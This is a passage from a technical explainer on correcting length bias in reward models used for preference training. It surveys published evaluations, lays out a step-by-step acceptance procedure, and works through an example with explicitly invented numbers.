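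For changes to the DPO loss, such as R-DPO or SamPO, the developer compares the trained models in the same way, because the classification doesn't depend on how the correction was applied.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on correcting preference learning, including many of the methods in the previous three sections. None reported enough to certify success:

- Five had at least one setting in which answers got worse, though for two of them (LOESS and the probe) that evidence comes from the re-evaluation above.
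- Twelve showed better answers after training but did not track a stated list of other features. Three of these tracked length, one of those three also tracked refusals, and none tracked confidence.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers.

One of the five is disputed. In the R-DPO experiments on Reddit summaries with $\beta$ at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the difference not significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. The survey's authors also proposed the standard it applies, and a method can fall short of that standard without having failed.

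### A procedure for accepting a correction

The following steps combine their recommendations with the audit described earlier.

1. **Hold out same-generator pairs.** Set aside whole prompts before fitting the correction, with content scores for both responses. Keep a second batch untouched for a final check, because choosing the correction's strength uses up the first.
2. **Split the accuracy.** Report it separately for pairs where the labeller chose the longer response and pairs where the labeller chose the shorter one. Then report how often the reward model picks the longer response when content is equal.
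3. **Optimise against the corrected reward.** Run best-of-N selection or a short training run from at least two starting models of different origin, and do the same with the original reward. Best-of-N is cheaper, but it can only choose among answers the starting model already gives.
4. **Track five things in the resulting answers:** correctness, length, formatting, stated confidence and sycophancy. Set the tolerances in advance. With four independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.
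5. **If quality falls, try weaker versions.** If some partial correction beats the original reward, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information, and a different method is needed.

The developer should also compare the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction. Halving every reward leaves the ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$. The scale of the rewards matters less for GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, and not at all for best-of-N.

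Zhao and colleagues followed much of this procedure with FiMi-RM. Besides the split accuracy and best-of-N tests described earlier, they used the corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the DPO model's answers shrank from 1,089 to 757 characters, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Accuracy on a separate test of instruction following rose from 17.4% to 19.0%. They did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

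Zhao and colleagues' split for Gemma2-9B shows how the second step can reveal changes that don't show up in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 67.3%, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% where the chosen response was longer and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% where it was shorter. They treat closer accuracy on the two groups as a sign of success.

A correction should not aim for equal accuracy on pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, a reward model that always recognised the better content, and guessed at random when content was equal, would match 71% of the labels in the first group and 56% in the second. Forcing those figures to be equal would penalise length. Something similar may have happened to the newer reward models that penalise verbosity. Fein and colleagues note that these models' developers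 had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses.

### One pass with invented numbers

A developer trains a reward model on pairs from the same labeller as in the invented audit. The first held-out batch is the 950 audited pairs of unequal length, which come from other prompts. The developer tries a full correction, strong enough to bring the average within-prompt correlation to zero, and one at half that strength.

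| Held-out pairs | Original | Full correction | Half correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within-prompt correlation | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| Accuracy, longer response chosen (589 pairs) | 85% | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy, shorter response chosen (361 pairs) | 50% | 78% | 69% |
| Picks the longer, content equal (400 pairs) | 66% | 42% | 51% |
| Picks the longer, longer one better (380 pairs) | 92% | 76% | 85% |

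The full correction gets a perfect result on the correlation check and has almost the same overall accuracy as the original. But it picks the longer of two equally good responses only 42% of the time (37% to 47%), so it favours short ones. The longer response is better in 380 pairs and worse in 170, so a reward model that ignored length and judged content perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.22. The half-strength correction comes close to that value.

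The developer next runs best-of-16 from two starting models. Model A wrote the pairs, and model B comes from another company. The test has 2,000 questions with known answers and 400 open prompts. On the open prompts, readers compare each pick with the original reward model's pick.

| Best of 16 | A, original | A, full | A, half | B, original | B, full | B, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 57% | 63% | 58% | 53% | 57% |
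| Average length (words) | 310 | 205 | 255 | 290 | 190 | 240 |
| Formatting marks per 100 words | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Stated confidence | 74% | 75% | 75% | 72% | 79% | 77% |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 30% | 31% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Readers prefer it to the original pick | – | 43% | 57% | – | 44% | 52% |

The margin of error is about 3 points for correct answers, just over 1 for confidence and 5 for the readers' preferences. With model A, the full correction is an overcorrection, because answers get worse while confidence, formatting and sycophancy stay within the margins. With model B, it is a harmful substitution, because confidence also rises by 7 points.

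At half strength, the correction works for model A. Readers prefer the shorter answers, correctness doesn't fall, and nothing else changes. With model B, confidence rises by 5 points and the answers are no better, presumably because model B's short responses are the ones that leave out doubts.

The developer repeats the half-strength test for model A on the second batch of held-out pairs and on new prompts. The figures are similar, so the developer starts a short training run with the same measurements. Model B keeps the original reward for now. Before trying again, the developer adds hedging pairs built from questions with known answers.
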